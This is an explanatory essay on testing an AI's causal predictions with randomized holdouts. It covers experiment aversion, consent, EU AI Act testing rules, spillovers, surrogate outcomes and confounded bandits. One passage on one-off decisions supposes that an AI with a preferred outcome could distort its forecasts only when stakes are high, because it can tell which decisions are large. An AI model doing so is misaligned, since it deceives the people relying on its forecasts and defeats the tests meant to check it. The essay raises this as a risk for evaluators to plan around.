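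In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) offer a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that randomly serves one or the other is unacceptable to 60%, even though nobody objects to randomization itself. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore argue that an experiment should be compared with the policy each person likes least. When they estimated this for seven of Meyer and colleagues' scenarios, the experiments scored 3.48 and the least-liked policies 3.44. In *Critical Condition*, the same researchers reported that people accepted company experiments whenever they accepted all the policies being tested.

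In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment, so no estimate was needed. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored below people's own least-liked policy. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. Although 44% ranked the experiment worst, 37% ranked it best.

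Whether people show an aversion to experiments depends on how researchers ask. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) describes seven replications with 5,200 people. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, the one that copied an original study found the same aversion, but the six with changed wording, more questions or participants from other countries found no general aversion. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replies that so many details changed at once that nobody can tell which one mattered. *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below both of the policies it compared. Respondents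 showed little aversion to trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because it was obvious that nobody knew what worked.

All these studies asked for opinions about imaginary cases. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, gave people a real decision about how a German program would offer new refrigerators to 200 low-income households. Only 39% of people in a survey had called an experiment the most moral option, but 72% of the public and 67% of a small group of policy-makers chose one when their choice might be carried out. Participants could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a financial reason to want information, but raising their chance of earning money this way made no significant difference to their choices. They were also choosing for other people, and someone willing to randomize strangers may still object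 to a coin toss about their own treatment.

People's aversion to experiments is probably real in some settings, but it is not so fixed that it rules out holdouts. It also does not settle whether a holdout is right, because people may object to an acceptable experiment or accept one that is wrong.

### Testing people without telling them

The best-known case of undisclosed testing is an experiment that Facebook published in 2014. For one week, Facebook changed the number of positive or negative posts it showed to about 700,000 users, to find out whether this affected their emotions. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* recounts that the public outcry was partly about the lack of informed consent.

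Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw, without asking them and with unknown effects on their mood. The experiment measured one of those effects. This is a fair defense of assigning users at random, but not of keeping the test secret. Users who don't know about a test can't refuse it or report harm from it. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people objected to the famous company experiments because the experiments included treatment that was objectionable in itself. On that view, Facebook would also have angered people by deliberately making everyone's feed gloomier.

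*Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research* reports that large technology companies run tens of thousands of such tests a year, most of them unnoticed. Many compare trivial details, such as the layout of a page, and asking for consent each time would be a nuisance. A holdout that changes medical, legal or financial advice is different because a person may act on that advice and be unable to undo the result.

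An organization can disclose that it settles some decisions by chance without spoiling the test. If it doesn't say which decisions, people in both groups know the same thing. If even this disclosure would change how people behave, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests telling them afterwards. This respects people less, because by then they can no longer refuse.

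### What the rules require

In the United States, the ethics rules for a project depend largely on whether it counts as research. Meyer and colleagues note that hospitals often classify tests like the checklist one as "quality improvement", which is exempt from the federal rules on ethics review and consent. Even for research, Vogt and colleagues say that review boards customarily waive consent for low-risk trials that would be impracticable if consent were required. Users usually have no such protection when a company tests its own platform. In the United Kingdom, according to Chislett and colleagues, doctors don't need a patient's consent to use a prediction model, and developers don't necessarily need it to train one on health records, though patients can opt out of having their data used for research.

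A clinic could describe the same coin toss as research on the drug or as maintenance of its software, so the description is a poor guide to risk. The amount of review should depend on what could happen to the patient.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows providers to test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions if they follow a testing plan that an authority has approved, according to INNOQ's summary. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and credit. Article 61, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires participants' freely given, informed consent before they take part. They must be told the purpose of the test and any inconvenience it may cause. Providers must also register their tests under Annex IX.

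A provider testing under these articles must therefore ask people before holding them out, but it could randomize those who agree. The articles are about providers testing their systems, so they may not cover a hospital or bank that randomizes a few decisions to check a system it already uses. Other laws, such as those on medical care and data protection, may apply.

A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act moved the main deadline for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring, to December 2, 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI was not postponed and has applied since August 2026. The amendment also added *Article 60a*, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in certain other regulated products. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's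 *AI Act* timeline (2025).

### Safeguards and who bears the risk

No single reply covers every holdout, but together they support some conditions that an organization can check before it starts:

- Someone other than the AI's developer should review the plan, including the evidence for each action apart from the AI's prediction.
- The draw should exclude people who could suffer immediate, serious harm, and a doctor or other responsible person should be able to overrule it.
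- People should know that the organization uses a draw. Where the stakes are more than trivial, they should be able to refuse before it takes place. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows which option is better and asking for their help.
- The holdout should be no larger than the decision requires, with a date or result that ends it.
- The organization should commit in advance to act on the results. Otherwise people take a risk for nothing.

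It should also work out who bears the risk, since an average can hide this. In the drug example, the test of whether to treat everyone randomizes 1,000 patients and causes 20 more relapses than their doctors' usual choices would, with 40 more among severe patients and 20 fewer among mild patients. Mild patients also gain most from the result, because treating everyone lowers their relapse rate from 19% to 10%, but the rate for severe patients only from 42% to 40%.

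The clinic as a whole makes up for its loss after 364 more patients, but the severe patients don't make up for their 40 extra relapses until the clinic has seen another 2,000 of them, or about 4,000 patients in all. The clinic's records omit severity, so it would not see this. If doctors write down their intended choice before the draw, the clinic can at least see that the harm falls on the patients they would have treated.

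The clinic could then give those patients better odds of getting the drug, or randomize them only with their explicit consent. It could also compensate those who lose out. A company that sells the AI and will profit from a successful test should pay the compensation.

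## What random assignment cannot show

Random assignment can't test every prediction, even if everyone affected agrees to it. The drug example suits it unusually well because the clinic makes the same decision hundreds of times, one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's, relapses appear quickly, and the drug works the same way no matter who chose it. Many decisions people want an AI's help with lack at least one of these features.

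### Decisions made only once

If a government decides only once whether to go to war, a 5% holdout has a 95% chance of leaving that decision unrandomized. If the decision is randomized, the government sees one outcome of one action, which is weak evidence about a probability. Suppose a random draw imposed the pause in AI training discussed earlier, and no disaster followed. The chance of that result would be 93% if the true risk were 7%, and 38% if it were 62%, so it would favor the lower figure by only about 2.4 to 1. A company that makes ten major decisions a year and randomizes 5% of them would need 172 years to collect 86 randomized cases, the number that could reveal the 28-point error in the drug example.

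Randomizing such decisions can also be reckless. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, discusses a 2022 market whose prices implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. The zone might cause a war, or declaring it might only reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive. Randomizing the decision could distinguish these explanations, but Dynomight hopes NATO never does so.

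However, the decisions in a holdout can differ from one another. Dynomight suggests collecting proposals for 100 expensive trials, letting people bet on the result of each, and funding a random 5% of them. The results of the funded trials settle the bets on them, and the funder can use the betting prices for the rest to choose more trials. An organization could test an AI in the same way on many different decisions, each made only once. Five results would be too few to judge the AI, but results could accumulate over several years. The results would apply only to the kinds of decisions that the organization was willing to make at random.

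A holdout on many small decisions estimates how large the AI's errors are on those decisions. Trusting the AI on large decisions because it did well on small ones assumes that its errors are similar on both, and no test on small decisions can confirm this.

There are good reasons to doubt that an AI that predicts the effects of small decisions well will do the same for large ones. A retailer's AI may predict the effect of a 2% price cut well because its data include thousands of them and competitors ignore them, but a 40% cut could start a price war. Managers also tend to think harder about large decisions and use more information that nobody records, so the records of those decisions may be more confounded. And if an AI prefers one outcome, it could distort its forecasts only when the stakes are high. It would be able to tell when to do this because the size of a decision is usually obvious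 from its description.

The organization can at least check whether the AI's errors grow with the size of the decision. Suppose they average 1 percentage point for decisions worth $1,000, 2 points for $10,000 and 4 points for $100,000. If the trend continued, they would average 16 points for decisions worth $10 million. Finding no trend would be more encouraging, but a $10 million decision would still be 100 times larger than any in the test.

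Large decisions are better divided into smaller ones where possible. A company that plans to move 40 offices to a new system could choose the order at random, then compare offices that have moved with those still waiting. Every office still gets the system eventually. A merger or a war can't be divided like this. For those, an AI's success on small randomized decisions is some evidence that it can tell causes from correlations, but it doesn't justify letting the AI decide.

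### When one case affects another

A small holdout can correctly measure how an action affects one person, but that effect may not hold when everyone takes the action. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and coaching makes an applicant twice as likely to be hired as an uncoached one. If a random 25 people get coaching, about 19.5% of them find a job, compared with 9.8% of the others. An AI that predicted this difference would pass the test. But if all 1,000 get coaching, there are still only 100 jobs, so each applicant has the same 10% chance as if no one had been coached.

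Holding out a few people after coaching everyone else doesn't solve the problem. With 975 people coached and 25 not, the rates are about 10.1% and 5.1%, so coaching still appears to double a person's chances. The effects of one person's treatment on others are called spillovers.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, measured displacement effects in a French program that offered intensive job counseling to young graduates. For each of 235 local labor markets, they first randomly chose the share of eligible job seekers who would get the offer: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which job seekers in each market would get it.

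According to the research center J-PAL's summary, *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, people offered job counseling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work after eight months than people in the same areas who weren't offered it. But those who weren't offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have long-term work than job seekers in areas with no program. The offer therefore helped by only about 0.4 points compared with having no program. An ordinary trial within each area would have measured the effect as 2.5 points.

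The estimate of displacement is uncertain. It was significant only at the 10% level, and Crépon and colleagues couldn't show that displacement grew as more people got the offer, possibly because they had too little data. Displacement was strongest where jobs were scarce. They also had no data on job seekers who were ineligible for the program, some of whom may have lost jobs to participants too.

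Assigning whole towns, schools or hospitals to the same action is called cluster randomization. It includes spillovers within each cluster but misses those between clusters, such as when people commute to the next town for work. It also needs more people, because those in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes. The standard formula multiplies the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. With 100 patients per clinic and ρ = 0.02, the multiplier is about 3. Confirming that a correct model is within 5 points would then take about 10,700 patients at 107 clinics, instead of 3,590 patients.

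Some markets have no separate clusters. If a ride-hailing company gives a discount to a random half of the riders in a city, those riders may take drivers away from the other half. The company can instead use time-based, or "switchback", randomization, choosing at random each hour whether the whole city gets the discount. This assumes that one hour's discount doesn't affect the next hour, which would be wrong if riders delayed their trips to wait for a discount. Longer periods reduce this problem but leave fewer of them to compare. Even then, the test would miss slow changes, such as more people deciding to become drivers.

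### Results that arrive late

When an outcome takes years to arrive, as with ten-year heart risk, researchers often use a surrogate outcome, which is an early result that stands in for the later one. If S is the surrogate, they estimate the later outcome as

P(Y|do(a)) = Σₛ P(Y|S=s) P(S=s|do(a))

The holdout provides the last factor, and older records provide the link between S and Y. This works only if the action affects Y entirely through S, and if S predicts Y in the same way for the people in the holdout as in the records.

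Suppose job counseling raises the share of people who have work after eight months from 40% to 50%. In older records, 80% of people who have work at eight months also have it at two years, compared with 40% of the others. The formula predicts that counseling will raise employment at two years from 56% to 60%. But if counseling mostly helps people find temporary jobs sooner, the additional people employed at eight months may be no more likely to have work at two years than they would have been without it, in which case the true long-term effect would be zero.

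Something like this happened in France, where J-PAL reports that the gains at eight months had disappeared by twelve. *Does Job Search Assistance Really Raise Employment?* found that another program raised employment in the first year, but the gains vanished in the second and turned into losses in the third. People who got help found work faster but also lost it faster, so having a job early on was a weaker sign of later employment for them than for other people.

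The best check is whether the surrogate would have predicted the long-term effect in past experiments that measured both. Even a surrogate that passes may fail for a new action that works differently. The organization should therefore keep following the randomized cases after it starts acting on the early results, and save the original predictions so it can score them later.

Effects can also change after a test ends. A reminder may work because it is new, then stop working once people are used to it. A small continuing holdout can detect this, as the random tax audits do for changes in compliance. But there is an ethical case for ending a holdout once the answer is clear, so a continuing one is better suited to low-stakes actions whose effects change quickly than to a proven medical treatment.

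### People who know that chance decided

An employee may work harder after a bonus because it shows that a manager values their work. A bonus awarded by lottery doesn't show that, so if an AI predicts the effect of a bonus that a manager chose to give, a holdout that awards bonuses at random tests a different action.

Heckman, who first described such problems in 1992, calls them randomization bias in *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited* (2020). Random assignment was developed for farming experiments, and he notes that "plots of ground do not respond to anticipated treatments of fertilizer". People do, and they can also refuse to take part.

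His main example is a trial of a US job-training program run by local centers. More than 90% of the centers the organizers approached refused to join. Of 228 centers asked about their concerns, 62% mentioned the ethics or public relations of random assignment. Many also worried about recruitment, because a center that had to turn away half its applicants would need to find more, and the extra applicants might be less suitable. To persuade centers to join, the organizers raised compensation sevenfold and, at some centers, reduced applicants' chance of rejection to as little as one in six. The centers that agreed were probably the ones the trial would disrupt least.

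According to Heckman, changes in who takes part don't bias the average effect if the program helps everyone equally, or if how much it helps people doesn't influence whether they take part. Otherwise, the trial measures the effect on a different group from the one the program would normally serve.

*Dealing with randomisation bias in a social experiment* (Sianesi, 2012) estimated the size of this problem in a British trial with over 16,000 participants. The program offered coaching and cash bonuses to help people keep a job and advance in it. The trial left out 23% of the eligible long-term unemployed and 30% of the eligible single parents. Some had refused random assignment, and others never got the chance to join. Some advisers had targets for getting people into work, which gave them a reason to keep the most employable people out of the trial and on their own lists.

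For the long-term unemployed, Sianesi estimated that the program's effect on earnings would have been 48% larger among all eligible people than it was among participants. For single parents, including eligible non-participants made no real difference. These estimates come from matching participants with similar non-participants, so unmeasured differences between the two groups could still bias them.

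People who lose the draw may also look for something similar elsewhere. In the US trial, some of them found other funding and took the same courses from the same providers. The trial then compares the program with people's next-best option rather than with no training. That is often more useful, but an AI that predicted the effect of training compared with none would look wrong.

If doctors write down their intended treatment before the draw, a holdout can partly check for randomization bias. At the clinic, 37% of ordinary patients on the drug relapse. Without such bias, the same share should relapse among randomized patients whose doctor intended to prescribe the drug and who were also assigned it by the draw. The two groups have the same kinds of patients and the same treatment, and differ only in whether chance decided the treatment. If 42% of the randomized group relapsed, the draw itself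 would seem to have added 5 percentage points. This check doesn't cover patients who avoid the clinic because of the draw.

### The greedy casino

A prediction can be causally correct on average and still lead to bad decisions, because the average leaves out what the decision-maker knows. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate this with a casino that has two slot machines. The casino has learned that a gambler's choice of machine depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. It sets the machines to pay less on whichever one the gambler is inclined to play. The four situations are equally common:

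| Situation | Gambler's inclination | Wins if they follow it | Wins if they play the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk, no blinking | Machine 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |
| **Average** | | **15%** | **45%** |

The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. Inspectors pay random gamblers to play a randomly chosen machine, and both machines pay out exactly 30% of the time, so the casino passes. Gamblers who choose for themselves win only 15% of the time on either machine:

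P(win|machine 1) = P(win|machine 2) = 15%

P(win|do(machine 1)) = P(win|do(machine 2)) = 30%

An AI that predicts a 30% chance of winning on each machine would pass a holdout perfectly. But if it told gamblers that the machines were equally good, they would play the one they were inclined to choose and win 15% of the time, when they could win 45% of the time by playing the other one. Standard bandit methods do no better here than choosing a machine at random, because they also compare only the machines' averages.

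The solution is to ask gamblers which machine they intend to play, then assign one at random and compare the machines' results separately for each intended choice. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best rule that uses people's intentions is at least as good as the best rule that ignores them. Using intentions brings no improvement if there is no hidden confounder.

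With only two actions, ordinary cases and a holdout can together reveal these averages even if nobody recorded intentions. Half of the gamblers prefer machine 1 and win 15% of the time on it. Everyone together wins 30% of the time on it, so those who prefer machine 2 must win 45% of the time on machine 1:

30% = ½ × 15% + ½ × 45%

The same calculation would show the clinic that 13% of patients whose doctors would not have prescribed the drug relapse when they take it. Recording intentions gives more precise results and is generally necessary when there are three or more actions.

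An expert's inclinations are often helpful, unlike those of the gamblers, which the casino's machines are designed to exploit. Suppose a different drug reduces relapse from 60% to 40% in severe patients but raises it from 20% to 30% in mild ones. If half the patients are severe, 35% relapse when everyone takes the drug and 40% when nobody does. An AI could predict both rates correctly and recommend the drug for everyone. But if doctors can recognize the severe cases and treat only those, 30% relapse. Before replacing its doctors' judgment, the clinic needs to compare the AI's advice with what the doctors would have done.

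Intentions can be hard to observe, because people change their minds. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, imagines a computer in a steering wheel that senses which way the driver is turning and sometimes turns the other way. To learn from these interventions, the computer has to sense the driver's choice accurately and act before the road conditions change. Learning from a series of choices is even harder, because changing the first one may change what the driver intends to do next.

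A single random assignment also can't separate the effects of several steps. Suppose a training course raises yearly earnings by $500, and a later work placement adds another $1,000 for the half of trainees who complete it. Randomly assigning people to the course would show an average gain of $1,000, but an AI that credited the whole gain to the course would also match this result. Heckman points out that measuring each step's effect would require randomizing at each step, which could disrupt the program even more.

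### When nobody can randomize

If random assignment would be too harmful or impractical, researchers can use methods that look for evidence in existing records. Most of these methods still need many cases, so they don't work for one-off decisions either. As Heckman notes, each also depends on an assumption that nobody can test.

Checking that an action came before an outcome doesn't show that it caused the outcome. Dynomight imagines a billionaire who buys a company, fires its terrible chief executive out of spite and then ruins the company. The firing comes first, but the billionaire's hatred causes both the firing and the ruin.

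A natural experiment uses circumstances that assign an action almost at random. In the 1850s, the physician John Snow compared cholera deaths in London houses supplied by different water companies. One company drew its water upstream of the city's sewage, and another drew it downstream. Both often served the same streets, and deaths were much more common in houses with the downstream water. This comparison shows the water's effect only if the houses had no other differences that affected cholera. Researchers can check only for differences that were recorded.

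Hanson has suggested using close elections in a similar way, by settling bets on a candidate's effects only when the vote is nearly tied. Chance then largely decides who wins. Dynomight points out that a narrow result can have its own effects. If one candidate tends to dispute close elections, the other candidate's narrow victory could lead to riots that a clear victory would not.

A decision threshold allows a similar comparison. Suppose doctors treat a heart-risk score above 25% as high. Among patients who score 24.9%, 20% take statins and 28% have a heart attack or stroke. Among those who score 25.1%, 80% take statins and 22% have a heart attack or stroke. Patients just above and below the threshold should be almost identical, so dividing the 6-point drop in heart attacks and strokes by the 60-point rise in statin use gives an estimate that statins reduce the risk by 10 percentage points.

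This assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold. It would fail if doctors also gave high-scoring patients more advice about diet, or remeasured some patients' blood pressure until their scores were high enough to justify treatment. An unusually large number of scores just above 25% would be a warning sign, but a normal pattern wouldn't prove that the groups were alike. The result also applies only to patients near the threshold, so it can't test a prediction about someone whose score is 5%.

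A negative control is an outcome that the action can't have affected. Suppose nobody at the clinic took the drug last year, when 60% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones relapsed. Among patients who now get the drug, 56% relapsed last year, compared with 24% of those who don't. The drug can't have caused this 32-point gap, so the two groups must have been different to begin with. Imbens and Xu used the same logic in their placebo test on earnings before job training.

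The clinic could also subtract last year's gap from this year's, which gives 13 − 32 = −19 points. This matches the drug's true effect on the patients who get it, but only because the gap would have stayed at 32 points without the drug. If doctors had chosen many patients just because they had an unusually bad year, the gap might have fallen to 20 points anyway. The drug's true effect would then be −7 points, but the calculation would still give −19. A negative control can also miss a problem. Last year's records would show no gap if severity affected only this year's relapses.

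The clinic could also run a sensitivity analysis, as Young and Dillon did, to see how strong a hidden confounder would have to be. In its records, patients on the drug relapse 37/24 = 1.54 times as often as the others. A standard measure called the E-value is

1.54 + √(1.54 × 0.54) ≈ 2.5

To explain the whole difference, a confounder that was 2.5 times as common among patients on the drug would also have to make relapse 2.5 times as likely. If one ratio were smaller, the other would have to be larger. Severe illness is nine times as common among patients on the drug and makes relapse three or four times as likely, so it is more than strong enough to explain the difference.

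The calculation is sound, but it can't show whether such a confounder exists. Analysts often compare the required strength with that of the strongest factor on record, which assumes that no stronger factor is missing. That assumption was wrong at the clinic, where the factor that mattered most was missing from the records. A result can also pass this test and still be exaggerated, as the Microsoft study showed. An organization deciding whether an action is worth its cost should therefore ask how strong a confounder would have to be to reduce the benefit below that cost, not to zero.
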